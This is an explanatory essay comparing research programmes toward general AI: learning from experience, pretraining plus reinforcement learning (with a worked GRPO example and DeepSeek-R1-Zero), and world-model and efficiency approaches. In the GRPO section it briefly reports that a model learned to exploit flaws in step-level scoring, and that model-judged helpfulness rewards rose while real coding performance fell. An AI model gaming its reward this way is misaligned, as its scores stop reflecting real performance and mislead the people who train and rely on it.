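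A mathematical proof or a computer program already exists inside a computer, which can often check it exactly. AlphaZero therefore best supports the conjecture that reward and experience are enough for tasks of this kind. It gives much less reason for confidence about tasks that involve other people or physical objects.

### From games to "The Era of Experience"

Silver and colleagues had already argued in 2021 that learning from a fixed dataset is not enough, because an agent can learn from it to solve only problems that are already largely solved in the data. Records of squirrels collecting nuts, for example, are unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. An agent that acts for itself can check its knowledge, correct its most pressing mistakes, and find behaviour that no one has recorded.

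Silver and Sutton turned this into a prediction about the whole field in "The Era of Experience", published in April 2025. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, they called for AI systems that learn from their own experience rather than from human knowledge. These agents would keep learning for months or years and use world models, internal simulations that predict the consequences of actions. Silver and Sutton expect experience to become far more plentiful than the human data behind today's systems, and eventually to produce superhuman abilities.

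Silver then left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. Sequoia Capital, which invested in the company, describes the startup's plan in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. The company wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers everything from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs through its own experience, without pretraining or imitating people. It would learn "in a world built to teach it".

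Investors have taken the idea seriously. David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, was negotiating to raise about $1 billion at a pre-money valuation of about $4 billion, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*. By September the company was valued at $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*). It has chosen Google Cloud to supply its computing power, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*).

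This means Ineffable Intelligence can afford a serious attempt, but it is not evidence that the attempt will work. The company does not appear to have published a technical result yet. The most informative result would be an agent that starts from nothing and learns useful skills in an open-ended world, along with a measure of how much experience it needed.

### Oak Lab and the big world hypothesis

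Sutton founded Oak Lab in July 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed. In The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, he calls current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and says they need fundamentally new ideas. The company's long-term goal is a trillion-parameter agent that keeps learning and planning as events unfold and runs on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

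Oak Lab's reasoning starts from what Sutton and Javed call the big world hypothesis. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises it as the view that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's picture of it is always approximate and needs constant updating. The world also contains other people, whose minds may be as complex as the agent itself. For example, a delivery robot that can store only 1,000 facts might work in a city with a million useful ones. It should store facts about the streets where it works now and replace them when it moves to another district. No amount of training before deployment could give it the right 1,000 facts for its whole life.

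The proof that Q-learning converges requires α, the size of the adjustments, to shrink over time. That suits a world with fixed rules, but in a changing world, an agent whose α has shrunk to almost nothing has practically stopped learning. In *The Oak Architecture*, Sutton proposes a design that gives every parameter its own α, and the agent learns each one by testing itself on new experience. The delivery robot could then keep its knowledge of the street plan nearly fixed while still adjusting its traffic estimates.

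In this design, the agent also invents its own smaller tasks from patterns it notices. This could help with the pebble problem, since an agent that practises persuading people or driving a truck may learn those skills long before they bring in any pebbles. It is not yet known whether an agent can choose useful tasks for itself in a world as complicated as ours.

### Why Sutton rejects synthetic data

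AI companies are running short of human text and increasingly train on synthetic (computer-generated) data. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of data…* cites Epoch AI's projection that developers will use up the stock of public human text, about 300 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), sometime between 2026 and 2032.

Sutton objects to synthetic data for two reasons. The first follows from the big world hypothesis. A simulation can contain only a tiny part of the physical world, and there is "no way we can have synthetic data for other people's minds". The second is that somebody has to decide what data to generate. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that depend on human knowledge. He thinks choosing the data by hand brings back the dependence on human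 knowledge.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that models get worse when developers train them repeatedly on their own output. Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues then found that this happens when synthetic data replaces human data, but not when developers add it to the human data. Companies already use synthetic data on a large scale. Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model on about 400 billion synthetic tokens, and Nvidia has released a collection of about 10 trillion.

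AlphaZero is hard to reconcile with a general ban on computer-generated experience, because a computer generated every game it learned from. Those games were reliable because the rules of chess are exact and could be simulated completely. Computer-generated experience can also be reliable in much of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Sutton's objection is strongest where no such check exists, as with a simulated customer who may react quite differently from a real one.

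### Simulated or real experience

Silver and Sutton co-wrote *Reward is enough* and "The Era of Experience", but their current plans differ. Silver's company intends to teach an agent in a simulated world. Sutton thinks any such world is far too small, and he wants agents to learn from the real world while they are in use. The two do not seem to have debated simulation in public.

Proponents of this view agree that an agent should have an internal model of the world. Sutton's design includes world models and planning, and real experience keeps correcting them. But an agent trained in an artificial world can learn that world's mistakes, and nothing in the training will reveal them. In terms of the prediction theorem from the work on AIXI, the mismatch D between the model and the truth keeps growing.

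Simulated experience is plentiful, so a company with enough chips can tolerate an algorithm that needs millions of attempts. But someone must first build a simulator rich enough to require general intelligence and accurate enough for the skills to work outside it. Real experience is accurate by definition, but it arrives no faster than events happen. An agent that learns from it cannot make anything like 44 million attempts, so Sutton's approach depends on finding much more efficient algorithms. Combining the two may take fewer resources than using either alone, with the agent learning the basics in simulation and correcting them in the real world. How much this helps depends on how much of the skill learned in simulation carries over.

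Training on human text is another way to reduce the amount of experience an agent needs. Sutton estimates that language accounts for perhaps a quarter of intelligence, and both companies want agents that learn from their own experience rather than from people. According to The Next Web, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compares language models to ghosts distilled from human writing, in contrast to animals that grow through experience, and considers improving these models a legitimate path. A pretrained model would give an agent much of the early competence that Silver and Sutton expect it to develop from scratch.

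## The view that pretraining plus large-scale reinforcement learning will get there

Most leading AI companies start from a pretrained model rather than from nothing, and apply reinforcement learning to very many tasks whose solutions a program can check. Supporters of this approach expect pretraining to supply knowledge and reinforcement learning to turn it into a general ability to solve problems. They accept that the learning is wasteful but think that companies can afford it.

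### The laboratories' bet

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, describes this view in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. The bet is that models trained on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of varied environments should learn to make progress on open-ended problems for weeks at a time, despite errors and ambiguity, which would basically be general intelligence. One such environment might be a copy of a software project with a feature missing, along with tests that a correct version would pass.

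This is Patel's wording, though he has doubts about the bet. The Chinese company DeepSeek makes a similar claim about its own work in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It says better reasoning comes from hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers, and enough computing power for reinforcement learning. It expects machines trained this way to overtake people on tasks a program can check, however difficult people find them.

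*AGI, ASI, A*I* (2026) quotes less definite remarks from other prominent researchers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued from the rate of improvement that general intelligence might arrive by 2026 or 2027. This argument extends a trend without explaining why it should continue. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought it "hard to know what we need". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described only about half of his company's effort as scaling.

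The companies have nevertheless put most of their new effort into this approach. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, they largely stopped scaling pretraining and turned to reinforcement learning on pretrained models, which produced OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Kyle Vedder claims that most training computation now goes into reinforcement learning environments, and he expects robotics to follow.

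### How pretraining shortens the wait for a reward

If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, a learner needs 1/p attempts on average to get its first reward. An untrained language model picks each token roughly at random from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, so its chance of producing a particular four-token answer is about 1 in 10²⁰, and it would need about 10²⁰ attempts. If pretraining raises the chance to 1 in 100, it needs only 100. At 4 cents per attempt, the first reward from the same reinforcement learning algorithm then costs $4 instead of $4 quintillion.

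Longer tasks need a better starting point because every step has to go right, as with the fifty-press lock. Developers therefore often add a stage called mid-training, in which the model continues to predict text, now with text that resembles the tasks it will face later. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, explains in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) that ordinary web pages contain too few examples of an agent carrying out a task step by step.

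Millidge also offers what he calls a speculative explanation of why a few rewards can then achieve so much. Pretraining provides information with every token, but most of it has little to do with succeeding at any particular task. A reward provides perhaps one bit for an attempt that may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, but that bit indicates whether the attempt succeeded. A pretrained model may need only a small adjustment, and Millidge reports that strong gains can appear within ten updates. He thinks the same method could never teach a model language from scratch, because that would take far too many bits.

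### One update of GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm for this kind of training. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. The critic is usually about as large as the model itself. GRPO does not need a critic because it compares several attempts at the same question.

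Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem:

1. A program checks the answers. Two are correct and get a reward of 1, and six are wrong and get 0.
2. The average reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread, is 0.43.
3. Each attempt receives an advantage, equal to its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. This is (1 − 0.25)/0.43 = +1.73 for a correct attempt and (0 − 0.25)/0.43 = −0.58 for a wrong one.
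4. The training program adjusts the parameters to make every token in the correct attempts more probable and every token in the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to the advantage.

The last step is crude because a pointless detour in a correct solution gets as much credit as the part that solved the problem. It takes many attempts for the parts that help to receive more credit overall.

A simplified case shows how the probabilities change. Suppose the model has two ways to approach the problem, one that always works and one that never does, and it picks the good one 25% of the time. Let θ be the natural logarithm of the odds of picking the good one, so θ starts at ln(0.25/0.75) = −1.10. For each small increase in θ, the log-probability of the good approach rises 0.75 times as much, and that of the bad approach falls 0.25 times as much. GRPO multiplies these rates by the advantages and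 averages over the eight attempts:

(2 × 1.73 × 0.75 + 6 × 0.58 × 0.25) / 8 = 0.43

With a step size of 0.5, θ rises by 0.22 to −0.88, and the probability of the good approach rises from 25% to about 29%. If later groups reflect the improving success rate, about 15 such updates raise that probability to 90%. A real model has billions of parameters and takes much smaller steps. The full formula also limits how much one round of training can gain from changing the probability of an attempt, and penalises drift from an earlier version of the model.

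### When every attempt fails

If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the outcome reward.

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalise |

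A model with a 25% chance of success on each attempt fails all eight attempts in about 10% of groups. At a 1% chance, it fails all eight in 92% of groups, and at 0.1%, in more than 99%. Pretraining therefore determines both which questions the model can learn from and how long it takes to succeed.

Several later methods try to waste fewer attempts. *DAPO* (2025) discards questions on which the model always fails or always succeeds, and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of others. It reached the same performance faster. But *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that this discards most of the hard questions, so the model trains mainly on problems of medium difficulty. It makes more attempts at the hard ones instead. A question with a 0.1% success rate takes about 700 attempts for an even chance of at least one correct answer. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) increases the advantage of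 rare correct answers, and its method beat GRPO on seven mathematics benchmarks. None of these methods helps when success is so unlikely that getting even one correct answer would take an infeasible number of attempts.

AlphaZero avoided this problem because its search gave it a target for every move. DeepSeek tried a similar search with language models but could not use it to keep improving them. A text has far more possible continuations than a chess position, and it is hard to train a network to judge a half-finished solution. DeepSeek also tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning, but found it hard to define a step or check whether it was correct, and the model learned to exploit mistakes in the scoring.

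The noise in GRPO's estimates also tends to grow with the length of the task. *To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with PPO in more than 1,200 training runs. In a simple pendulum-control task, GRPO needed only 4 attempts per update to beat a version of PPO that relied heavily on its critic when each attempt lasted 5 actions. With 200 actions, it needed 65,536 attempts per update to catch up. The difference between short and long tasks was much smaller for language models. GRPO matched the better versions of PPO at about 1,000 attempts per update in short mathematics problems and about 2,000 in long command-line tasks.

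### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In early 2025, DeepSeek published the best-known open example of this approach, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The company started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and applied GRPO without first training the model on worked examples of good reasoning.

The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. For each update, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 updates. The researchers allowed up to 32,768 tokens per attempt at first and doubled the limit late in training.

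On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. With a majority vote over several attempts, it reached 86.7%. Its answers also became much longer. The model increasingly went back over its own work, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. Training did not reward this directly, but attempts in which the model caught its own errors were more often correct.

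DeepSeek estimates that this training cost $202,000, assuming each chip rents for $2 per hour. That is about 4 cents per attempt. The estimate excludes pretraining, which gave the model its initial score of 15.6%.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero had already learned a great deal before reinforcement learning began, though its name recalls AlphaZero. DeepSeek acknowledges that the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, including many examples of reasoning, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. The reinforcement learning could therefore select and strengthen behaviour that the model already produced some of the time. Memorised test questions are a less likely explanation for the scores, because DeepSeek-R1, a more polished successor, solved 75% of the problems in the 2025 AIME, which took place after its training.

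DeepSeek's failures also show how much the starting model matters. When its researchers applied the same kind of training to general models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, AIME scores did not improve meaningfully, and the models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Size is not the only factor, since a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics reached 22.3%. In another experiment, a 32-billion-parameter model reached 47.0% through reinforcement learning, while a model of the same size trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 reached 72.6%.

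R1-Zero's gains were uneven. It mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and it scored 46.6% on an instruction-following test, compared with 58.6% for the base model. To produce R1, DeepSeek added human-edited examples, about 800,000 further training samples and a second round of reinforcement learning, which raised the score to 83.3%. Wei and colleagues note that most open-source work has since switched to GRPO. Researchers have also moved from single questions to agents that use tools. The command-line agents in Wei and colleagues' study could take up to 64 turns per task.

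### Paying once for a skill

The economic case for wasteful learning is that a company trains a model once and can then copy it as often as it likes:

cost per use = training cost / number of uses + running cost

Patel says that models are only a millionth as sample-efficient as people during training. Supporters reply that companies can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions. If people used R1-Zero a billion times, its reinforcement learning would add about 0.02 cents to the cost of each use, and a method that cost a hundred times as much would add 2 cents.

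A model can need far more experience than a person and still cost less to train per worker, because a trained model can be copied. Suppose it costs $100,000 to train one accountant. Training a million accountants then costs $100 billion, because each has to learn the job separately. If a model needs a thousand times as much experience at the same price, training it costs $100 million, or $100 for each of a million copies. If it needs a million times as much, the cost per copy is $100,000, the same as for a person. In general, ignoring running costs, a model that needs k times as much experience as a person breaks even at k copies, or at fewer if its experience is cheaper.

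This argument is strong for skills that many people need and that change slowly. It is much weaker for knowledge of one company's customers or filing system, because a single buyer would have to cover the whole cost. If a skill goes out of date every few months, its cost also has to be recovered in that time. DeepSeek's experiments suggest that a competitor that can collect a model's solutions may be able to train its own model for much less, which is a further problem for investors.

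The argument also assumes that money can buy the necessary experience. Patel notes that a thousand agents can work on identical copies of a software project, but Amazon would soon block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. He thinks this is one reason models have been slower to learn to operate ordinary websites and applications, even though success is often easy to check. Developers can build imitation websites, and better coding models should make that cheaper, but no budget would let them rerun an election a million times.

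### Learning within a session

Supporters point to in-context learning as a way for models to acquire skills that a company cannot teach in advance. The model adapts to information given during a session, with no change to its stored parameters. If it learns quickly this way, it may not matter that its original training was slow.

Reinforcement learning can reward this kind of adaptation. Suppose a model practises on thousands of different two-button combination locks that show when a press is wrong. It may learn to remember each mistake and try the other button next time. It can then open a new fifty-press lock within one session, in at most 51 attempts. The user sees the model learn quickly, even though its training might have taken millions of attempts.

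Patel describes how supporters extend this idea to whole jobs. A new employee may take six months to become useful, but perhaps a model could keep six months of experience in its context, the text it can use during a session. It would then not need continual learning, in which a system keeps updating its stored parameters while in use. If an employee reads, hears and writes 50,000 tokens a day, six months of work comes to about 6 million tokens, nearly a hundred times the longest attempt DeepSeek allowed in training R1-Zero.

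A model with a larger memory may not be able to use it well. Amodei told Patel that a model trained on short contexts may perform worse when it is run on long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that skill at short tasks may not carry over to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. If he is right, developers will have to train models directly on very long tasks, which means fewer attempts for the same money. A model also loses what it learns in context when the session ends, unless someone saves it or trains it into the parameters.

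### What supporters think could go wrong

DeepSeek says that reinforcement learning depends on a reliable reward, which is hard to obtain for tasks such as writing. When it used another model to score answers for helpfulness, the scores kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. It therefore used this kind of reward only in the last 400 updates of R1's training. It also did relatively little reinforcement learning on software engineering, because checking each attempt took too long.

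Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, asked three researchers for the most likely technical reason the world might still have no superintelligent machines in 2036. Millidge answered that models might become extremely good at everything people put into a training environment or test and still fall short in the real world. He considers this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already produces some improvement outside the training tasks. Schulman, now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said that whatever models do worst, such as exercising judgement or checking their own work, could keep limiting progress. A researcher does not become a hundred times as productive by using a model that writes far more code than a person. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, suggested that the current recipe may be far from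 the best learner that could run on a chip.

In his own essay, Millidge adds that the general problem of exploration is far from solved. Pretraining has mostly let developers avoid it, because a model trained on text about a vast range of human behaviour rarely has to discover a basic strategy. For harder tasks, he sees two options: collecting human data covering nearly all economically valuable work, or showing models enough examples of people exploring that they learn how to explore.

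## The view that a more efficient way of learning must come first

A third group of researchers agrees that a machine could learn to be generally intelligent, but doubts that present methods can achieve this at an affordable scale. Its best-known members include Ilya Sutskever, Yann LeCun and François Chollet. Sutskever thinks that too little of what models learn carries over to new situations, LeCun thinks they learn to predict the wrong things, and Chollet thinks the field mistakes skill for intelligence. Each has co-founded a company to look for better methods.

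### Sutskever on generalisation

Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he says that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning they do worse in situations that differ from their training. In his example, a user asks a coding model to fix a bug. The model introduces a second bug, and when the user points this out, it brings back the first. Yet models that make such mistakes do very well on hard programming tests.

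Sutskever explains the mismatch by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for only 100 hours and also does well. He and Patel both expect the second student to have the better career. Models are like the first student but train even more narrowly, because developers give them every competition problem they can find, plus generated variations. Sutskever suspects that developers also choose reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the tests they want to pass, which would raise scores more than usefulness.

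One response is to add more training tasks. Suppose that office work consists of 10,000 kinds of task and that a training environment for each costs $1 million. If learning one task doesn't help with any other, covering them all costs $10 billion. If a model also learns nine related tasks from each environment, 1,000 environments are enough, and the cost falls to $1 billion. Better generalisation also helps with tasks that nobody thought to include, which extra spending on environments cannot do.

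People may learn quickly only because they inherit much of what they need from evolution. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but starts with eyes and reflexes that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He infers that people have a better general method of learning. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since mathematics may draw on much older abilities, such as a sense of space and quantity. Human learning also shows only that efficient learning is possible, not that researchers will soon reproduce it. Sutskever allows that neurons may do more computation than we think, which would make human learning harder to reproduce.

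One improvement Sutskever expects is wider use of value functions, which estimate how well a task is going before it ends. The critic in PPO is an example. Without a value function, a model that works on a problem for thousands of steps learns nothing until someone grades its answer. If a good value function shows after 1,000 steps that an approach is hopeless, the model can immediately learn not to choose it again. DeepSeek found it hard to train a network to evaluate unfinished solutions, but Sutskever dismisses this as a "lack of faith in deep learning".

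Even so, he thinks a value function only speeds up what reinforcement learning could do without one. He considers poor generalisation the more fundamental problem. He says he has ideas about how to fix it but won't discuss them publicly, so outsiders can't assess them.

Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies had a recipe that reliably gave better results with more data and computation. He thinks another hundredfold increase would make a difference but not transform what models can do, so progress will again have to come mainly from research. He expects that a system that learns as well as a person will arrive in 5 to 20 years. He thinks it would resemble a very bright 15-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor on the job.

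Testing a new idea need not take much computing power. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that Sutskever helped create in 2012, used two graphics chips. The first experiments with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64. But as Patel points out, the transformer became standard only after people had tested it with more and more computing power. A small experiment can identify a promising idea without showing whether it will work at scale.

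The prediction that present methods will stall is mostly a matter of judgement. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* notes that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

### LeCun on what to predict

LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has said that "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). He wants machines to learn how the world works mainly by observing it, then use that knowledge to plan. He has long compared intelligence to a cake in which learning by observation is the cake itself and reinforcement learning is only the cherry on top. Observation provides more to learn from because every second of video contains something to predict, while rewards are rare.

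The difficulty is deciding what to predict. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video, and most of the detail is unpredictable. Suppose a camera films a car passing a tree, and the random movement of the leaves accounts for 99% of the change between frames. A model that predicts every pixel can reduce its error by at most 1% by learning how the car moves. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, gives a similar reason for its approach in *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026).

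His alternative is JEPA, the joint-embedding predictive architecture. It predicts a summary of what comes next rather than the raw picture:

1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the present scene x into a list of numbers, s(x). This is the summary.
2. An encoder does the same for a later or hidden part of the scene, y, to give s(y).
3. A predictor, P, estimates s(y) from s(x) and, if the machine is acting, from its action a.
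4. The training program adjusts the networks to reduce the distance between the estimate and s(y):

error = ‖P(s(x), a) − s(y)‖²

The encoder can omit the leaves from its summary and keep the car. But it could also collapse, which means turning every scene into the same row of zeros, so that its predictions are perfectly accurate but useless. A common way to prevent collapse is to compute s(y) with a slowly updated copy of the encoder that is not trained directly on the prediction error.

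LeCun's argument is a good reason to avoid predicting every pixel. It is weaker against language models, which don't learn from pixels and, as Transformer notes, have had to build complex representations of language to predict it well. For it to apply to them, he must also claim that general intelligence requires an understanding of the physical world that text cannot provide. That is plausible for robots but much less obvious for programming or mathematics.

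### How a world model saves experience

A world model predicts the consequences of actions, so an agent can try them out in its own predictions before trying them in reality.

Suppose a robot arm has 12 possible positions and 3 possible movements, and only one sequence of five movements puts a cup on a shelf. There are 3⁵ = 243 sequences. A robot that tries them one after another may need 243 real attempts, or 1,215 movements, and will probably break some cups. A robot with a world model could proceed as follows:

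1. It tries each movement once in each position and records the result. This takes 36 movements, plus a few to get from one position to another.
2. It uses these records to predict the outcome of all 243 sequences.
3. It carries out the first movement of the best sequence.
4. It compares the result with its prediction, corrects the model if necessary, and plans again.

If the owner then wants the cup on a different shelf, the robot can make a new plan without new experience. A robot that had learned only one successful sequence would have to start searching again.

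Unlike AlphaZero, which had the exact rules of its games, an agent with a learned world model has to discover the rules, and its errors add up over a long plan. Step 4 limits this buildup by checking against reality often. According to Transformer, this kind of planning still works only for fairly short, specific tasks.

### Evidence that better algorithms need less data

The best-known early success is EfficientZero, which Weirui Ye and colleagues described in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021). They gave the agent 100,000 decisions in each of 26 Atari games, or about two hours of play per game. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%, its mean score was 194% and its median was 109%. DQN, DeepMind's Atari agent of 2015, used about 500 times as much play.

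EfficientZero builds on MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game. MuZero trains that model only to predict things that help it choose moves, such as rewards. Ye and colleagues also trained the model to predict a summary of the next screen, which is very close to LeCun's idea. Of their three main changes, removing this one hurt performance the most.

This is strong evidence that an algorithm can greatly reduce how much experience an agent needs. But the median was only just above 100%, so the agent still did worse than the tester in many games. It also learned each game separately, and Atari games give frequent feedback.

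DreamerV3 trains its policy on sequences of events that its world model generates, rather than using the model to search for a plan before each move. Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced it in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) and used the same settings for more than 150 tasks. It was the first agent to collect a diamond in the video game Minecraft without human examples or a hand-designed series of lessons. Collecting a diamond requires gathering wood, making tools, mining iron and digging deep underground.

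DreamerV3 received a reward for each of 12 milestones toward finding a diamond in Minecraft, and blocks were made easier to break. It needed about 30 million steps, or 17 days of continuous play, to find its first diamond, which takes an experienced person about 20 minutes. DreamerV3 solved a difficult exploration problem, but it did not learn as efficiently as a person.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that relies more on observation. Dreamer 4 learned from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play of Minecraft, then practised entirely inside its own world model. It found diamonds without having played the real game during training, using about a hundredth of the data used to train an earlier OpenAI agent, but it succeeded in only about 0.7% of attempts.

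Meta's V-JEPA 2 applied LeCun's approach to robots. Meta trained the model on more than a million hours of internet video, and then on only 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. It could then control arms in two laboratories where it had not been trained, by predicting the results of different movements and choosing those that brought the scene closest to a picture of the goal. It picked up and placed objects, including ones it had not seen before, in roughly 65% to 80% of attempts.

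V-JEPA 2 learned from a lot of data overall, since a million hours is about 114 years of video. By using video that already existed, it needed less robot experience, which is slow and expensive to collect. For feasibility, this saving may matter more than the total amount of data. But placing a cup is a short task with a visible goal, so these results provide little evidence about how to learn a profession efficiently.

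### Chollet on skill and intelligence

Chollet's objection starts from his definition of intelligence in "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019). ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* summarises the definition as "skill-acquisition efficiency on unknown tasks". The full version measures how efficiently a system acquires skills across a stated range of tasks, taking account of its prior knowledge, its experience and how far it has to generalise. A simplified formula is

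intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Priors are what the system knows about the task when training starts. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. Generalisation difficulty measures how far the task goes beyond what the training examples explain. If a solution that fits the training examples also handles the whole test, the difficulty is zero, and even perfect skill adds nothing to the score.

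Suppose two systems reach the same skill at the same task, and each starts with priors of 0.2. One needs 0.2 units of experience and the other needs 0.8. If intelligence is measured as skill divided by the sum of priors and experience, the first scores 1/0.4 = 2.5 and the second scores 1/1.0 = 1. On this measure, skill that a developer adds through more data or built-in knowledge is not evidence of intelligence. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to give the solver only a few examples of each unfamiliar rule, so that they test how efficiently it learns. In a 2024 announcement, ARC Prize argued that solving such puzzles by brute-force search demonstrates skill but not intelligence.

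Many people reasonably reject Chollet's definition. The Decoder reports that Chollet contrasts two older views of intelligence: Marvin Minsky's, which concerns machines that can do tasks people already do, and John McCarthy's, which concerns machines that can handle problems they were not prepared for. Someone who holds Minsky's view has no reason to conclude from Chollet's definition that present methods will fail, and would consider inefficient learning a problem only because it is expensive.

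That cost could still be decisive. If each skill costs $10 million to train and 1,000 skills cover most work, the total is $10 billion, which large companies can afford. If a million businesses each need five new skills of their own every year, the total is $50 trillion a year. So Chollet's concern is justified even without his definition if useful work keeps producing tasks new enough to need fresh training.

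As a remedy, he proposes program synthesis guided by deep learning. Program synthesis is the search for a short program that reproduces a few examples. With 50 building blocks and programs eight blocks long, there are 50⁸, or about 4 × 10¹³, possible programs. Checking them all at a million per second takes about 15 months. If a neural network narrows each choice to three likely blocks, only 3⁸ = 6,561 programs remain, and the search takes less than a hundredth of a second. But the search fails if the network leaves out the right block at any step. If the network includes the right block 95% of the time at each step, the search misses the correct program in about a third of cases.

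Chollet considers 2024 a turning point because language models began to adapt to new problems while solving them, and he noted that a specialised version of OpenAI's o3 matched human performance on ARC. So his objection applies most clearly to systems that rely only on skills acquired before being given a task.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

Simple methods with more computation have a long history of outperforming clever ideas, and *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives examples from several fields. In 1997, a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. About 20 years later, Go programs that used search and self-play overtook those built on expert knowledge. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and in computer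 vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones.

According to Sutton, building in human knowledge has repeatedly helped at first and satisfied the researcher, but progress then levelled off, and the breakthrough came from scaling up search and learning. A supporter of large-scale reinforcement learning can therefore expect LeCun's and Chollet's designs to level off and be overtaken in the same way. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a more recent study in which general techniques for stabilising training outperformed improvements designed specifically for reinforcement learning.

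However, in the essay Sutton praises methods that keep improving as computation grows, without endorsing a particular one. He names search and learning as the two that seem to improve without limit. He advises researchers to build in only "meta-methods" that can discover the complexity of the world for themselves. A learned world model and a program search guided by a neural network both fit this description. Pretraining on human text is harder to reconcile with the essay, because it gives the model what people have already discovered. Sutton regards present deep learning as inefficient and founded Oak Lab to replace it.

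His argument also depends on computation becoming steadily cheaper, but gathering real experience does not get cheaper in the same way. When a lack of experience limits learning, a world model uses computation to reduce the amount of real experience needed, which is in the spirit of the essay.

The lesson does give a useful test for new algorithms, which is whether their advantage grows with scale. If a new method needs a tenth of the computation at every level of performance, a competitor whose computation grows fourfold each year can reach the same results with the old method in under two years. A method that improves the exponent of the scaling law is much harder to match by adding computation. Halving the error above the floor takes about 1,000 times as much computation with an exponent of 0.1, but 32 times as much with an exponent of 0.2. A result at one scale cannot distinguish these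 cases, so researchers need to compare methods across several scales.

### What the companies have shown so far

In July 2026, Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026) reported that SSI was worth about $32 billion but had no product and had given no public demonstration. Nvidia agreed to invest after seeing some of SSI's secret research, and the deal should increase the company's training capacity about tenfold. Sutskever said he had research worth scaling. This fits his view that research should identify what to scale, but an investor's private approval is weak evidence that he has found it.

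In August, 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) reported that SSI had published no research in its two years and described rumours of a first model. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* relayed unconfirmed claims that the model could update its parameters while reading a document, which would be a form of continual learning. SSI appears not to have released a model by early October.

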